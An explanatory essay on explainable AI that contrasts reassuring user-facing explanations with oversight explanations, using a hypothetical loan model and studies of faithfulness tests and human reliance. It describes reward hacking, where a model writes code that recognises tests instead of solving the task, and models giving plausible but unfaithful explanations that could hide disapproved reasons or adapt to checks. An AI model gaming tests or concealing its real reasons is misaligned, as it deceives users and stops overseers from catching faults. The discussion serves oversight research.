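# Explanations that reassure users and explanations that catch misaligned AI

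## Two purposes an explanation of an AI system can serve

An explanation of an AI system is an account, in words, numbers or pictures, of why the system produced a particular output or how it works in general. People who use a system or are affected by its decisions mostly want to understand an outcome and decide whether to accept it. An explanation written for them is a user-facing explanation, and its makers usually judge it by the satisfaction, trust or acceptance it produces. Developers, auditors and monitors want to know whether the system behaves as intended. They need an oversight explanation, which should be judged by whether it would reveal a fault.

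A hypothetical bank uses a model trained on records of past loans to score applications from 0 to 100, and it lends to anyone who scores 60 or more. The bank's policy is not to consider where applicants live, but nobody removed postcodes from the records, and the model came to rely on them heavily. One applicant scores 48. She lost 3 points for her debts, 2 for her short credit history, and 15 for her postcode.

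The bank writes to her that her debts are high for her income, that her credit history is short, and that both lowered her score. All of this is true. The letter is clear and polite, it gives her something to work on, and she accepts the refusal. Meanwhile an auditor runs her application again, changing only the postcode to one that carries no penalty, and the score comes out at 63, high enough for the bank to lend her the money. Nobody could learn about the postcode's effect from the letter. Its advice is also poor, because if she cleared her debts and waited for her credit history to lengthen, she would reach only 53 and the bank would refuse her again. The auditor's result reveals the postcode's effect, but she could act on it only by moving house.

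### How developers train a language model, and how it explains itself

The bank's model does one narrow thing, but much of the present concern is with language models, which produce text and can take on almost any task that people can put into words. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the work of more than 100 independent experts, describes how developers make them. In pre-training, developers feed a model huge amounts of text and other data for weeks or months, and an algorithm adjusts the strength of its internal connections whenever it makes mistakes. In post-training, they refine the model, and one of their main tools is reinforcement learning, which rewards desirable outputs and penalises undesirable ones. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the reward goes to outputs that people, or a model imitating their judgements, rate highly. For mathematics and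 computer code, developers can often reward answers that a program has confirmed are correct.

Both kinds of reward are only proxies for what the developers want. Suppose they reward a model whenever its code passes a set of tests. The model may learn to write code that recognises those tests and returns the expected results without solving the problem. This is called reward hacking, which means scoring well on the training measure without doing what the measure was meant to reward. Misalignment is broader and covers any case in which a system pursues or does something other than what its developers and users intend. The bank's model is misaligned in this sense, although nobody would say it has a motive.

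A language model can also write explanations, and it matters whether it writes them before or after it answers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the example of a riddle about a thing that is dark in the morning, lives up high until it is ground, and stays dry until it is drowned. One system immediately answered that it was a sugar cube. It then explained line by line how the answer fitted the riddle, saying for example that a sugar cube is white but looks dark once it is in the coffee. A second system wrote out its working before it answered. It considered a pencil, coffee beans and a candle, and correctly chose a coffee bean.

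A chain of thought is text that a model writes while working towards its answer. The defence of the sugar cube is a post-hoc explanation, one that the same system or a separate method produces after the output. A reader who did not know the solution might find the defence persuasive. The chain of thought is more rambling, but it lets a reader see which other answers came up. Whether it also records what produced the answer is an empirical question.

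Post-hoc explanations of other kinds of model usually come from a separate method. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, objects to the common practice of building a second model to explain a first one that nobody can read. Rudin argues that such explanations are often unreliable and can mislead, and that for high-stakes decisions it would be better to use a model simple enough to be its own explanation. The bank, for example, might use a one-page scorecard, which would show the postcode if it counted towards the decision.

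### Who asks for explanations, and who gets them

*Stakeholders in Explainable AI* (Preece, Harborne and colleagues, 2018) sorts the people with an interest in explanations into four communities. Developers want help with testing and debugging. Theorists want to understand how neural networks work. Ethicists, who in the paper include lawyers, journalists and politicians as well as computer scientists, want assurance that a system is fair and that someone can hold its owners to account. Users need to decide whether to act on an output, or to justify having acted on it. The paper defines users broadly. If an insurer prices its policies with an AI tool, the employee who operates it, the company's director and the client are all users.

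The paper then borrows a distinction from software engineering. Verification means checking whether the engineers built the system correctly, and validation means checking whether they built the right system. The paper suggests, "at risk of overgeneralising", that developers and theorists lean towards verification and so want explanations drawn from a model's inner workings. Users and ethicists care more about what the system does, and post-hoc explanations often suit them.

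This puts the loan applicant and the auditor in the same group, which is odd but partly right. The auditor only had to test the model's behaviour, not look inside it. But the bank's letter is a post-hoc explanation too, so the difference between an explanation that reassures and one that exposes a fault cannot simply be whether its author looked inside the model. A warning elsewhere in the paper is closer to the real difference. When an explanation picks out sensible-looking features, readers are prone to confirmation bias unless they also see counterfactual cases, which show how the output changes when the input does. The auditor's second run was such a case.

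Satisfying users is still a serious aim. The research literature barely represents users, but Preece and colleagues call them the most influential of the four communities and expect that failing to satisfy them would be the most likely cause of another "AI winter", a collapse of investment like the one that followed the 1980s boom.

In practice, explanations of individual predictions went mostly to engineers and data scientists, who used them chiefly to check models before release. *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* (Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues, 2019) reports this from interviews with roughly fifty people at about thirty organisations. Around twenty of them were data scientists whose teams did not yet use explanation tools, and the rest described how their organisations had used them. Of the eight deployments the paper tabulates, five served engineers, the other three served loan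 officers, risk analysts and content moderators, and none served the people the predictions were about.

Some of these checks caught problems, as oversight should. One company had trained two detectors on the same videos, one for smiles and one for raised cheeks. Heatmaps, which mark the parts of an image that most affect a model's output, showed that the cheek detector was relying on the mouth. Smiling and raised cheeks tend to occur together, so the model had learned a shortcut, much as the bank's model did with postcodes.

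Another organisation in the study helps financial institutions explain their credit models. It uses Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing the winnings of a joint game among the players, to divide a model's prediction among the features of an application. Before a model goes live, risk analysts review these values to check that it uses the same features a human would use for the task. That review would have a good chance of catching a model's use of the postcode. However, the organisation also compared methods by how well their explanations matched human intuition, and a rival method called LIME did badly on this measure. Bhatt and colleagues found that organisations generally still treated the judgement of domain experts as the ground truth for explanations.

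If an explanation surprises an expert, either the explanation is inaccurate or the model is doing something strange. With LIME, there were independent reasons to suspect the explanation, since other researchers had traced the method's instability to its random sampling. But an organisation that routinely discarded surprising explanations would also discard the one that showed the postcode. Many of the engineers in the study did better by investigating mismatches.

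Most of the organisations that had deployed explanations belonged to a single non-profit, the Partnership on AI, and the interviews predate today's language models. *Understanding Stakeholders' Perceptions and Needs Across the LLM Supply Chain* (Balayn, Corti and colleagues, 2024) partly updates the picture through interviews with 71 people at ten private organisations, all of whom build or use language models. Developers and quality assessors asked for technical detail to help them choose models, debug systems and spot harms. Designers and product managers stressed what to disclose to customers, for example to gain their support. People in the same industry wanted explanations for both purposes, and the purpose tended to differ by department.

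### Where the contrast comes from

The tension is older than neural networks. In the 1970s and 1980s researchers built expert systems, programs that applied hand-written rules drawn from specialists. MYCIN, one of the best known, advised doctors on treating infections. *Customized Explanations Using Causal Knowledge*, a chapter by Wallis and Shortliffe based on a 1982 paper, lists four functions of a good explanation in such a system. The explanation lets builders examine the reasoning when errors arise, assures users that the reasoning is logical, may persuade them that unexpected advice is appropriate, and can teach them what they do not know. Only the first of these is oversight in the sense used here.

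An expert system could explain itself by displaying the rules it had applied. These explanations were accurate but incomplete, and often unhelpful. When a doctor asked whether MYCIN would treat a certain blood infection with the antibiotic carbenicillin, the program recommended carbenicillin together with a second drug and gave no reason for the combination. The rule did not include the reason, which is that the two drugs reinforce each other.

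Wallis and Shortliffe addressed this by adjusting the detail. Their prototype rated every concept in a causal chain for complexity and left out those that did not suit the user's level. For a near-novice, it explained that an overactive parathyroid gland leads to high blood calcium, which leads to kidney stones. If the user asked for more, it put back intermediate steps such as the breakdown of bone. The user always saw a shortened version of the same chain.

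Wick and Thompson (1992) went a good deal further in *Reconstructive expert system explanation*, arguing that a record of the program's steps suits the engineers who maintain it, but that an effective explanation for an end user often has to reorganise the actual line of reasoning substantially and bring in other knowledge. In the resulting design, described by Barzilay, McCullough and colleagues (1998) in *A New Approach to Expert System Explanations*, the expert system runs unchanged, and a separate process then constructs a causal chain from the input data to the system's conclusion, so the line of explanation is separate from the line of reasoning. Wick (1994), in *Explanation as a Primary Task in Problem Solving*, writes of "reconstructing plausible connections" and adds that where a system's strategy is too complicated for the user, the explainer could substitute one that is easier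 to understand.

At the bank, such an explainer would have the application, the refusal, and ordinary knowledge about lending. It would attribute the refusal to debts and a short credit history, reasons any loan officer would recognise, and might never mention the postcode.

Wick defended the approach by arguing that human experts work this way too. They cannot recall every step they took, so they rebuild an account from partial memories and textbook knowledge, and this freedom may be part of why their explanations are good. Wick also thought the approach could help with checking a system, because an explainer that tried to justify a rule the system had learned from experience might find exceptions to it. Barzilay and colleagues objected mainly to the extra work, since the explainer has to repeat much of the reasoning. That may have been the right concern at the time, because an engineer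 could always go back to the record of rules. A neural network has no such record in readable form, so a reconstruction may be the only explanation available.

In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) accepts that post-hoc explanations can be useful without revealing how a model works, and points out that humans are interpretable only in this sense, if at all. But Lipton warns that developers who optimise explanations "to placate subjective demands" might, deliberately or not, produce ones that are plausible but misleading. Lipton compares this to hiring and college admissions, where decision-makers cite virtues such as leadership or originality when the real ground is often race or gender. A model could easily produce the same kind of explanation. In one line of work that Lipton discusses, researchers trained one model to play a game and another to put its strategy into words.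 They trained the second model on what human players had said about their own play, so its output would sound like a good player's reasons whether or not those were the reasons for the move.

### How a field could drift towards reassuring explanations

Herman (2017), in *The Promise and Peril of Human Evaluation for Model Interpretability*, turned this worry into a distinction and a mechanism. Herman has in mind explanations that are themselves simple models, such as a small decision tree that approximates a large neural network. A descriptive explanation strategy produces the closest match to the underlying model that the chosen format allows, say a decision tree with fewer than ten levels. Researchers can measure the match with an ordinary error score, such as the average squared difference between the two models' predictions. A persuasive strategy gives up some of that match to suit the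 preferences, knowledge or limits of the reader. The label is harsher than the definition. Simplifying an explanation so that a person can take it in already counts as persuasive. (Later researchers speak of an explanation's faithfulness, how accurately it reflects what produced the output, and its plausibility, how convincing it is to a reader.)

Researchers test their explanation methods on people, who understand and trust a model more readily when it matches what they already expect. Methods that happen to exploit this score better, so journals and conferences publish them and other researchers copy them. This can happen without bad intentions, and without anyone knowing which trait raised the scores. After several rounds, the field has moved towards explanations that fit what Herman calls "implicit human cognitive bias", the expectations and habits of mind that users share. Where users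 are wrong about a model, explanations that agree with their mistake eventually score higher than explanations that agree with the model.

The loan example shows where that point lies. Suppose a loan officer knows the bank's policy and expects the applicant to score 63, but the model gives her 48. Herman suggests that one way to make the pull explicit is to add a term to the error score. This term is the squared gap between the user's expectation and the explanation's prediction, multiplied by a weight between 0 and 1 for how firmly the user trusts their own judgement. With the weight at 0, the best explanation predicts 48, as the model does. With the weight at 1, it predicts 55.5, the value of e that minimises (48 − e)² + (63 − e)². The loan officer will find 55.5 less surprising than 48, but it misstates the model's score in the direction that hides the postcode's effect. Tests on human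 subjects could exert the same pull without an explicit term, and then nobody would know the size of the weight.

Herman's position paper reports no experiment, and its premise that tests on people steer the field is open to doubt. *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (Suh, Hurley and colleagues, 2025) found 18,254 papers on explainable AI in a large database. Of these, 253 mentioned human testing in their titles or abstracts, and 128, or 0.7%, had carried it out. The true share is probably higher, because the search would have missed any study whose abstract used other words. An earlier survey by Nauta and others, which Suh and colleagues cite, found that one in five of 300 papers from leading conferences had tested with users. Even by that count, most methods seem to be published without formal tests on people.

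This weakens Herman's argument as stated, but a looser version still holds. A third of the papers in Nauta's sample relied on anecdotal evidence alone, which generally means examples that looked right to the people who chose them. Suh and colleagues often encountered the view that a method was "intuitively obvious" and needed no test. Many researchers who did run studies asked participants little more than whether they thought the output was explainable, yes or no. These human reactions can select for agreeable explanations as well as a formal experiment can, perhaps better, since none of them involves checking the explanation against the model. Neither paper measures how far the field has drifted toward such explanations.

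RLHF could cause the same kind of selection within a single system, without a journal. Explanations are among a language model's outputs, so if people rate the agreeable ones more highly, training will favour them.

In the loan case, the conflict arises only because the model relied on the postcode. If the model had used only her debts and credit history, the same letter could have satisfied the applicant and given the auditor an accurate account. The applicant cannot tell from the letter which of these models was used to reject her application. This raises the questions of when an explanation meets one standard but not the other, and how anyone would notice.

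## Convincing, faithful and correct explanations

The bank's letter was plausible, meaning that it convinced its reader, but it was not very faithful to how the model reached its decision. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) insisted on distinguishing plausibility from faithfulness in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, and many later papers follow them. Neither guarantees that the model's output is correct.

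Jacovi and Goldberg also want researchers to treat faithfulness as a matter of degree. Every explanation simplifies, so anyone who looks hard enough will find a mismatch with the model. The letter is partly faithful because it accounted for 5 of the 20 points that the applicant lost, but it isn't faithful enough to help an auditor.

### How the three properties come apart

Experiments on language models give real examples of several of these combinations. In one common task, a model reads a short text and a statement, then decides whether the text implies the statement, contradicts it or leaves it open. *The Probabilities Also Matter* (Siegel, Heess and colleagues, 2024) gives an example where the text describes people riding in a carriage pulled by four horses, and the statement is that the horses were scrawny. The model first answered that the text left this open. When the researchers inserted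 "joyous" before "horses" in the text, the model answered that the text contradicted the statement and explained, "The horses are joyous, so they are not scrawny." This reasoning is wrong, since a joyous horse can be scrawny. But the explanation seems faithful because it names the word that changed the answer, so a reader can see exactly where the model went wrong.

*Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale* (Siegel, Heess and colleagues, 2025) reports a convincing but unfaithful explanation of a right answer. The model was asked whether a text implies that an older man is outdoors. In the text, he sweeps the ground while someone else enters a building. According to the dataset's answer key, this implies that he is outdoors, but the model was almost certain that the text left it open. When the researchers described the building as "greyish", the model switched to the right answer with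 94% confidence. It explained that sweeping the ground implied being outdoors. Most readers would accept that explanation, but the man was also sweeping the ground in the original text, when the model gave the other answer. The explanation does not mention that the building is greyish.

An explanation can also be both unfaithful and incorrect when the answer is right. In *Faithfulness Tests for Natural Language Explanations*, Atanasova, Camburu and colleagues (2023) gave a model a text about a man in a black suit playing in an orchestra. When they changed the statement "A tall person in a suit" to "A tall person in a blue suit", the model correctly switched its answer to contradiction, but its explanation was that a man is not a tall person.

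The bank's letter was convincing but largely unfaithful, and it defended a decision that was wrong under the bank's own policy. A printout of every calculation inside a large neural network would be faithful but would convince nobody, because nobody could follow it.

Checking the answer therefore reveals little about whether the explanation is faithful. *FaithCoT-Bench* (2025) is a benchmark of chains of thought labelled as faithful or unfaithful. Of the 790 that led to correct answers, 185 were unfaithful, nearly a quarter. The correlation between correctness and faithfulness was 0.29, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one.

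### Testing faithfulness by changing the input

Nobody can tell whether an explanation is faithful just by reading it. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that people who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. Comparing it with reasons written by humans does not test faithfulness either, because those reasons describe how the model ought to decide. The type of system is also no guarantee. Rudin prefers models simple enough to serve as their own explanations, but Jacovi and Goldberg treat "inherently interpretable" as a claim that researchers still have to test. For example, some researchers regarded attention weights, which control how much a model draws on each word of its input, as a built-in explanation until later studies cast doubt on this.

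Researchers can observe how the output changes when they change the input. The three cases above all come from the counterfactual test, which Atanasova and colleagues introduced. The researchers record the model's answer, insert one or more words into the input and run the model again. If the answer changes but the new explanation doesn't mention the inserted words, the explanation fails. The auditor at the bank did much the same by changing the postcode, and the letter would fail the test.

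In this form, the test is easy to pass dishonestly. Siegel and colleagues noticed that a model could get a perfect score by repeating its whole input as the explanation, since it would then mention every word that mattered along with every word that did not. They proposed to measure whether explanations mention influential words more often than uninfluential ones. Suppose that researchers make 100 insertions, with these results:

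| | Explanation mentions the word | Explanation does not mention it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word changed the answer | 30 | 20 | 50 |
| Word did not change the answer | 10 | 40 | 50 |
| Total | 40 | 60 | 100 |

The original test looks only at the top row, where 30 of 50 explanations pass, or 60%. The correlation uses both rows. For two yes-or-no variables it is the product of the two cells where influence and mention agree, minus the product of the two where they disagree, divided by the square root of the product of the four row and column totals:

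(30 × 40 − 20 × 10) / √(50 × 50 × 40 × 60) = 1,000 / 2,449 ≈ 0.41

A model would score 1 if it mentioned every influential word and no others, and 0 if it mentioned influential and uninfluential words equally often. If the model repeated its whole input every time, the correlation would be undefined because the mentions would never vary.

This yes-or-no version comes from the 2025 paper. The 2024 version instead measures how much the model's probabilities shift, by adding up how much the probability of each possible answer rose or fell and halving the sum. This is fairer because the yes-or-no version would count a rise from 1% to 49% in an answer's probability as no change, but could count a rise from 49% to 51% as a full change. The word "joyous" produced a shift of 0.7, out of a maximum of 1.

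Both versions depend on how often the insertions matter, and random insertions seldom do. On one of the datasets in the 2025 paper, only 1.4% of them changed one large model's answer. Suppose the model in the table still mentions 60% of influential words and 20% of the others, but only 10 insertions in 1,000 are influential. It then mentions 6 words that mattered and 198 that did not, and the correlation drops from 0.41 to 0.10, although the model explains itself the same way as before. Siegel and colleagues therefore proposed a further measure, for which they request explanations of different lengths and compare the two rates directly. Other scores overstate faithfulness instead. *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) describes one that counts a failure only when the answer changes and the explanation omits the cause. With 10 changes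 in 1,000, a model that never mentioned the cause would still score 99%, so the paper also reports how often explanations mention the cause when the answer changes.

### What the test misses

Some of the gaps are technical. Siegel and colleagues inserted only single adjectives and adverbs, so their results don't cover other kinds of influence. If a text already contains one sufficient reason for an answer, adding a second will change little, even if the model relies on both. The scoring is based on matching the word itself, so it misses synonyms and counts "the colour is irrelevant" as a mention of the colour. An inserted word might also shift the model's focus to another part of the text, which would then be the real reason for the answer. Atanasova and colleagues acknowledge this, but suspect it is rare and think an explanation should mention the word anyway.

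Random insertions also produce strange sentences. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) avoids them by using real records that differ in a few features, and measures how well an explanation helps predict the model's answers on similar records. The bank's letter would also do badly on this test, because its readers would wrongly expect the applicant to get the loan once she had cleared her debts and built a longer credit history.

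Parcalabescu and Frank (2023) argue more fundamentally, in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations*, that such tests measure only self-consistency, because they compare a model's outputs with one another. Consistency with the model's behaviour is necessary for faithfulness but not sufficient, since the part of the network that produces the answer might share little with the part that produces the explanation. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) likewise classifies existing measures of this kind as operating on text and behaviour. A failed test is therefore more informative to an overseer than a passed one, because it shows that the explanation left out something that influenced the answer, whatever was happening inside the network.

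The most serious gap for oversight is in testing whether models disclose motives they have reason to hide. Siegel and colleagues note that their tasks involve common sense, so an accurate model can probably give explanations that are both faithful and plausible. If models were faithful except where humans would disapprove of their real reasons, these tasks would overestimate their faithfulness. For example, a model might readily mention that a horse was described as joyous but not that it relied on a postcode. Training a model on the test could make this worse, because the model might learn to mention adjectives and adverbs and little else. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) concludes more generally that a check must be able to refute an explanation, and that whatever produces the explanation must not have been able to adapt to the check during training.

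### Why satisfying explanations feel true

Ordinary readers cannot run such tests. They have to go by whether an explanation makes sense to them, and psychologists have found that people misjudge how much they understand. *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes a much-cited experiment by Rozenblit and Keil (2002), in which participants learned to use a seven-point scale and rated how well they understood the way 48 items worked, such as zips and can openers. They then wrote step-by-step explanations of four of them, answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, read an expert's explanation and rated themselves again. Participants rated their understanding higher before they had to explain than afterwards. Rozenblit and Keil called this the illusion of explanatory depth. It was larger for mechanisms than for facts such as capital cities, for the plots of films or for procedures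 such as cooking pasta.

The participants may have been less deluded than this suggests. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* points out that someone who asks how a Bluetooth speaker works usually wants to know how to connect a phone to it. People who rate their understanding of a zip may likewise be accurately reporting that they can use one. Heck (2026), in *Uncovering Illusions of Understanding*, adds that every scientific explanation is incomplete, which makes it odd to call all incomplete understanding an illusion. Keil (2010), in *The Feasibility of Folk Science*, suggests that science works even though scientists' understanding may not be so different from laypeople's.

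But a practical, partial understanding is enough only if the part people understand is correct. The letter misled the loan applicant about what would get her a loan, and she needed to know that, not how the model worked. Rozenblit and Keil also tested what people thought they already knew, not how well they thought they understood something after being given an explanation. *Misconceptions in Physics Explainer Videos and the Illusion of Understanding* cites research suggesting that learners are especially prone to overestimate their understanding when someone explains things to them.

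In *Inference to the Best Explanation* (1991), the philosopher Peter Lipton (not the Lipton who wrote *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*) distinguished the likeliest explanation, which is most probably true, from the loveliest, which would provide the most understanding if it were true. Saying that opium puts people to sleep because it has a dormitive (sleep-inducing) power is very likely but not at all lovely. Many conspiracy theories are lovely because they would explain a great deal if true, but they are very unlikely.

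Lipton thought that loveliness is often a guide to likeliness, and that scientists are right to use it as one. This is a serious argument for trusting a sense of understanding, but it transfers badly to explanations of AI systems. "He is sweeping the ground" is a lovely explanation of why the man is outdoors, and probably the true one. It failed the test as an explanation of why the model said he was outdoors. A reader who knows about the world but not about the model can judge only the explanation of why the man is outdoors, and may easily assume that a good reason for the answer was the model's reason.

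In *The Seductions of Clarity*, Nguyen (2021) describes how manipulators can exploit the feeling of clarity. People cannot investigate everything, so they need some signal that they have thought enough about a question. Nguyen proposes that they often stop when things feel clear and continue when they feel confused. Someone who wants others to accept a bad system of ideas can therefore make it feel clear, so that they stop before they find its flaws. Nguyen argues that such a person has an advantage over honest explainers, who also have to get things right. Genuine understanding lets people connect facts, sort new cases and explain things to others with ease. A manipulator only has to reproduce the feeling of ease, and only until the audience stops asking questions.

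This can happen without anyone intending to manipulate people. Nguyen borrows the idea that if an institution's metrics survive and spread because they are seductive, then being seductive is part of their function, whatever their designers intended. Herman gives a similar account of how research on explanations could drift. Nguyen presents the claim about clarity as a plausible hypothesis that needs more experiments. There is better evidence for a narrower version of it, that people are more likely to believe a statement that is familiar or printed in a legible typeface.

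Nguyen cites an analysis by Reber and Unkelbach, who concluded that trusting what is easy to process works well when people meet more true statements than false ones, and works better the higher the ratio. But this trust can be right most of the time even when ease doesn't help readers tell faithful explanations from unfaithful ones. Suppose that 90 of every 100 explanations are faithful, and that 80% of the faithful ones feel clear but only 40% of the unfaithful ones do. Of the 76 that feel clear, 72 are faithful, or 95%, so clarity helps readers pick out faithful explanations. Now suppose that developers select explanations for clarity until 80% of the unfaithful ones feel clear too. Of the 80 that feel clear, 72 are faithful, or 90%, so readers would do equally well by trusting every explanation. Confusion no longer helps them either, because the unfaithful share of the unclear explanations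 has fallen from 25% to 10%, the same as in the whole set.

People can stop relying on a misleading feeling only if they find out that it misled them. Nguyen gives bridge-building as an example of a field with clear feedback, where a bad theory leads to bridges that fall down. A refused applicant gets no such feedback, because she never sees the score she would have had with another postcode.

### Whether explanations should aim to convince

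Much of the field has nevertheless tried to produce explanations that convince. *Why is plausibility surprisingly problematic as an XAI criterion?* (2023) cites figures from the survey of explainable AI (XAI) by Nauta and others. Of 181 papers that proposed a new explanation method and tested it quantitatively, 68 measured plausibility, the most common of twelve criteria. Researchers usually measure it by calculating how far the words or image regions that the method marks as important overlap with those that people marked, without asking anyone to read an explanation.

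Jacovi and Goldberg object partly on ethical grounds. They imagine a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that the judge takes to be the model's actual reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst kind here, because it has legal consequences and, unlike an obviously bad one, wouldn't put the judge on guard.

The 2023 paper goes further and opposes plausibility as a criterion even where explanations are reasonably faithful. It agrees that plausible explanations increase people's trust in individual decisions. But some of those decisions will be wrong, and users who discover that a plausible explanation misled them may lose trust in the whole system. The paper also rejects the idea that a good AI explanation should resemble a human one. People and models decide in different ways, so human reasons are the wrong standard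 for a model's reasons, even though human labels are a sensible standard for its answers. It would keep plausibility only as an intermediate step towards something useful, such as making explanations more convincing when the decision is good than when it is bad.

That would help users but would not be enough for an overseer. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a fictional system that highlights random meaningful words when its answer is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. People would make better decisions with this system because they would trust the nicer-looking explanations, but the highlights would have nothing to do with the model's reasons. The 2023 paper avoids this problem by assuming that explanations are faithful, so its proposal depends on tests like those above.

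Plausibility matters too, because an explanation is useless if nobody can follow it. Jacovi and Goldberg make much the same point. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) examines systems in which one component selects words from a text and a second makes a decision from those words alone. By the usual standard, the selected words are a faithful explanation because the second component had nothing else to go on. But the first component could make the decision itself and signal it through the position of the words, for example by choosing words near the beginning for yes and near the end for no. To test whether this was possible, Jacovi and Goldberg trained another model to predict the decisions from the positions alone. For one system that classified film reviews, the model was right 69% of the time, against 50% for guessing. This does not prove that the second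 component used the signal, but the usual definition of faithfulness does not rule it out. They concluded that an explanation must also work in the way its readers will assume it does.

Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, treats plausibility, faithfulness and usefulness as complementary, and holds that explanations should be understandable as well as faithful. Few would disagree, and part of the dispute is about what "plausibility" means. Sun uses it for how coherent and understandable an explanation appears, while Jacovi and Goldberg use it for how convincing the explanation is. "Your postcode lowered your score by 15 points" is easy to understand, but a loan officer who knows the bank's policy might refuse to believe it. Overseers need explanations they can understand, including ones they would rather not believe.

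Recent experiments suggest that improving one quality often does not improve the other, so it matters which one researchers aim for. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) asked language models to explain their answers by editing the input so that the answer would change. When prompted to pick out the words that looked like evidence before editing them, models gave explanations that were more like human ones but less faithful.

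Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (November 2026) ran a broader test on image classifiers in *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*. They placed pictures of clothing on photographic backgrounds and added a misleading clue to the type of garment, such as a coloured square in the corner. They then compared two ways of training a model to ignore the clue. One rewarded the model when its heatmap fell on the garment. This raised the share of the heatmap's weight on the garment by up to 14 percentage points on average, but raised accuracy by at most 1.6 points on images where the clue no longer helped. The other trained the model on images with everything except the garment removed. It raised accuracy by up to 4.8 points but improved the heatmaps less.

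Neither kind of improvement reliably made the heatmaps more faithful. Dembinsky and colleagues measured faithfulness by altering parts of the image and checking whether the parts the heatmap ranked highest affected the output most. In one case, where the square had matched the garment in 95% of the training images, a combination of methods seemed to have worked. The model was more accurate without the square and relied more on the garment, and the heatmaps had moved onto the garment, but they had become less faithful. Dembinsky and colleagues think this was probably because training had moved the heatmaps further towards the garment than it had moved the model.

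The size of these effects may not carry over to other systems, because the images were artificial and the results of such tests depend on how researchers alter the images. The same study found that heatmaps from models without the special training could be highly faithful, because they highlighted the coloured square. A coloured square is a bad reason to call something a coat, so a developer looking for faults would want to see that the model relied on it.

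## Whether explanations help people notice wrong answers

People who read an AI system's explanation usually have to decide whether to accept its answer. A good explanation could make mistakes easier to see, but it could also make people more likely to accept any answer, right or wrong. Researchers have run many experiments to find out which happens, and their conclusions depend a good deal on what they measured.

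### Four things that user studies measure

*Metrics for Explainable AI* (Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues, 2018) defines satisfaction as the degree to which users feel that they understand a system. Its questionnaire asks people how far they agree that an explanation is satisfying, seems complete, has enough detail and so on. In a small trial on everyday topics, such as how cruise control works, eight volunteers gave an average of 42.75 points to explanations that experts had tried to make good, and 30 to ones that the researchers had deliberately made sparse and partly wrong. So the scale can probably identify bad explanations when readers know something about the subject. But one item asks whether the explanation lets users judge when to trust the system and when not to, and people can sincerely agree and still judge badly.

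Stated trust is how much people say they trust a system when asked. Hoffman and colleagues note that a minimal scale needs only two questions: whether people trust the machine's outputs and whether they would follow its advice. Acceptance is how often they do follow it. Appropriate reliance is accepting the system's output when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong, so it can require less trust as well as more. *Principles of Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2021) likewise argues that explanations should raise trust only where trust is justified.

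Hoffman and colleagues hypothesized that these measures are connected. They expected satisfying explanations to improve users' mental models, meaning their understanding of how the system works, and this to lead to appropriate trust and better decisions. The hypothesis could plausibly be wrong.

Suppose that a loan officer at the bank reviews 100 of the model's recommendations, and that half of them are wrong. She does this once without explanations and once, with a similar batch, with them:

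| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Right recommendations accepted (out of 50) | 35 | 40 |
| Wrong recommendations accepted (out of 50) | 20 | 25 |
| Total accepted | 55 | 65 |
| Correct decisions | 65 | 65 |

The officer finds the explanations clear, says she trusts the model more, and accepts 10 more recommendations. But she makes no more correct decisions than before, because the explanations make her 10 percentage points more likely to accept a recommendation, whether it is right or wrong.

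Suppose the model is right 90 times out of 100, and she accepts right and wrong recommendations at the same rates as before. Without explanations she accepts 63 of the right ones and rejects 6 of the wrong ones, which makes 69 correct decisions. With explanations she accepts 72 and rejects 5, which makes 77. Her accuracy rises by 8 points although she is no better at telling right from wrong. If she accepted everything without reading it, she would make 90 correct decisions. Higher accuracy therefore does not show that explanations help people notice mistakes. To show that, researchers have to report separately how often people accept right answers and how often they accept wrong ones.

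### Experiments with older systems

*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) reviewed several studies that seemed to favour explanations, on tasks such as spotting fake hotel reviews and predicting loan defaults. People did better with explained advice than alone, but the AI would have done better still on its own. In one experiment on fake reviews, people were right 51% of the time alone and 75% with the AI's help, while the AI alone was right 87% of the time.

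Bansal and colleagues thought that a 2005 study of book recommendations by Bilgic and Mooney might be an exception, although it had not compared explanations with simpler aids, such as showing the system's predicted rating. Bilgic and Mooney had drawn an early version of the distinction at issue here. An explanation can promote a book, by getting someone to choose it, or it can help people choose books that they will be satisfied with once they have read them. (This is satisfaction with the book, which is a much stricter test than satisfaction with the explanation.)

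Bansal and colleagues gave explanations a fairer test by choosing tasks on which people and the AI were about equally accurate, so that each could correct the other. They recruited 1,626 people to judge whether beer or book reviews were positive, or to answer logic questions from the Law School Admission Test (LSAT). Some participants saw the AI's answer and its confidence. Others also saw an explanation, which was highlighted words or phrases for reviews and a short written argument for LSAT questions. After screening, each condition had around 100 people.

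On beer reviews, people working alone were right 82% of the time and the AI 84%. People working with the AI reached 89% when they saw only its confidence and 88% when they also saw its explanation. Adding explanations did not measurably improve accuracy over showing confidence alone on any of the three tasks. For beer reviews and LSAT questions, this was because explanations of the AI's answer made people more accurate when it was right and less accurate when it was wrong, much as in the loan officer's case.

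On book reviews, however, people did about 5% better with an explanation than without one when the AI was wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest that the AI's mistakes were mostly obvious ones, which people working alone would not have made. Participants also learned after each review whether they had been right, so they may have come to rely on the AI less, though the researchers did not test this directly.

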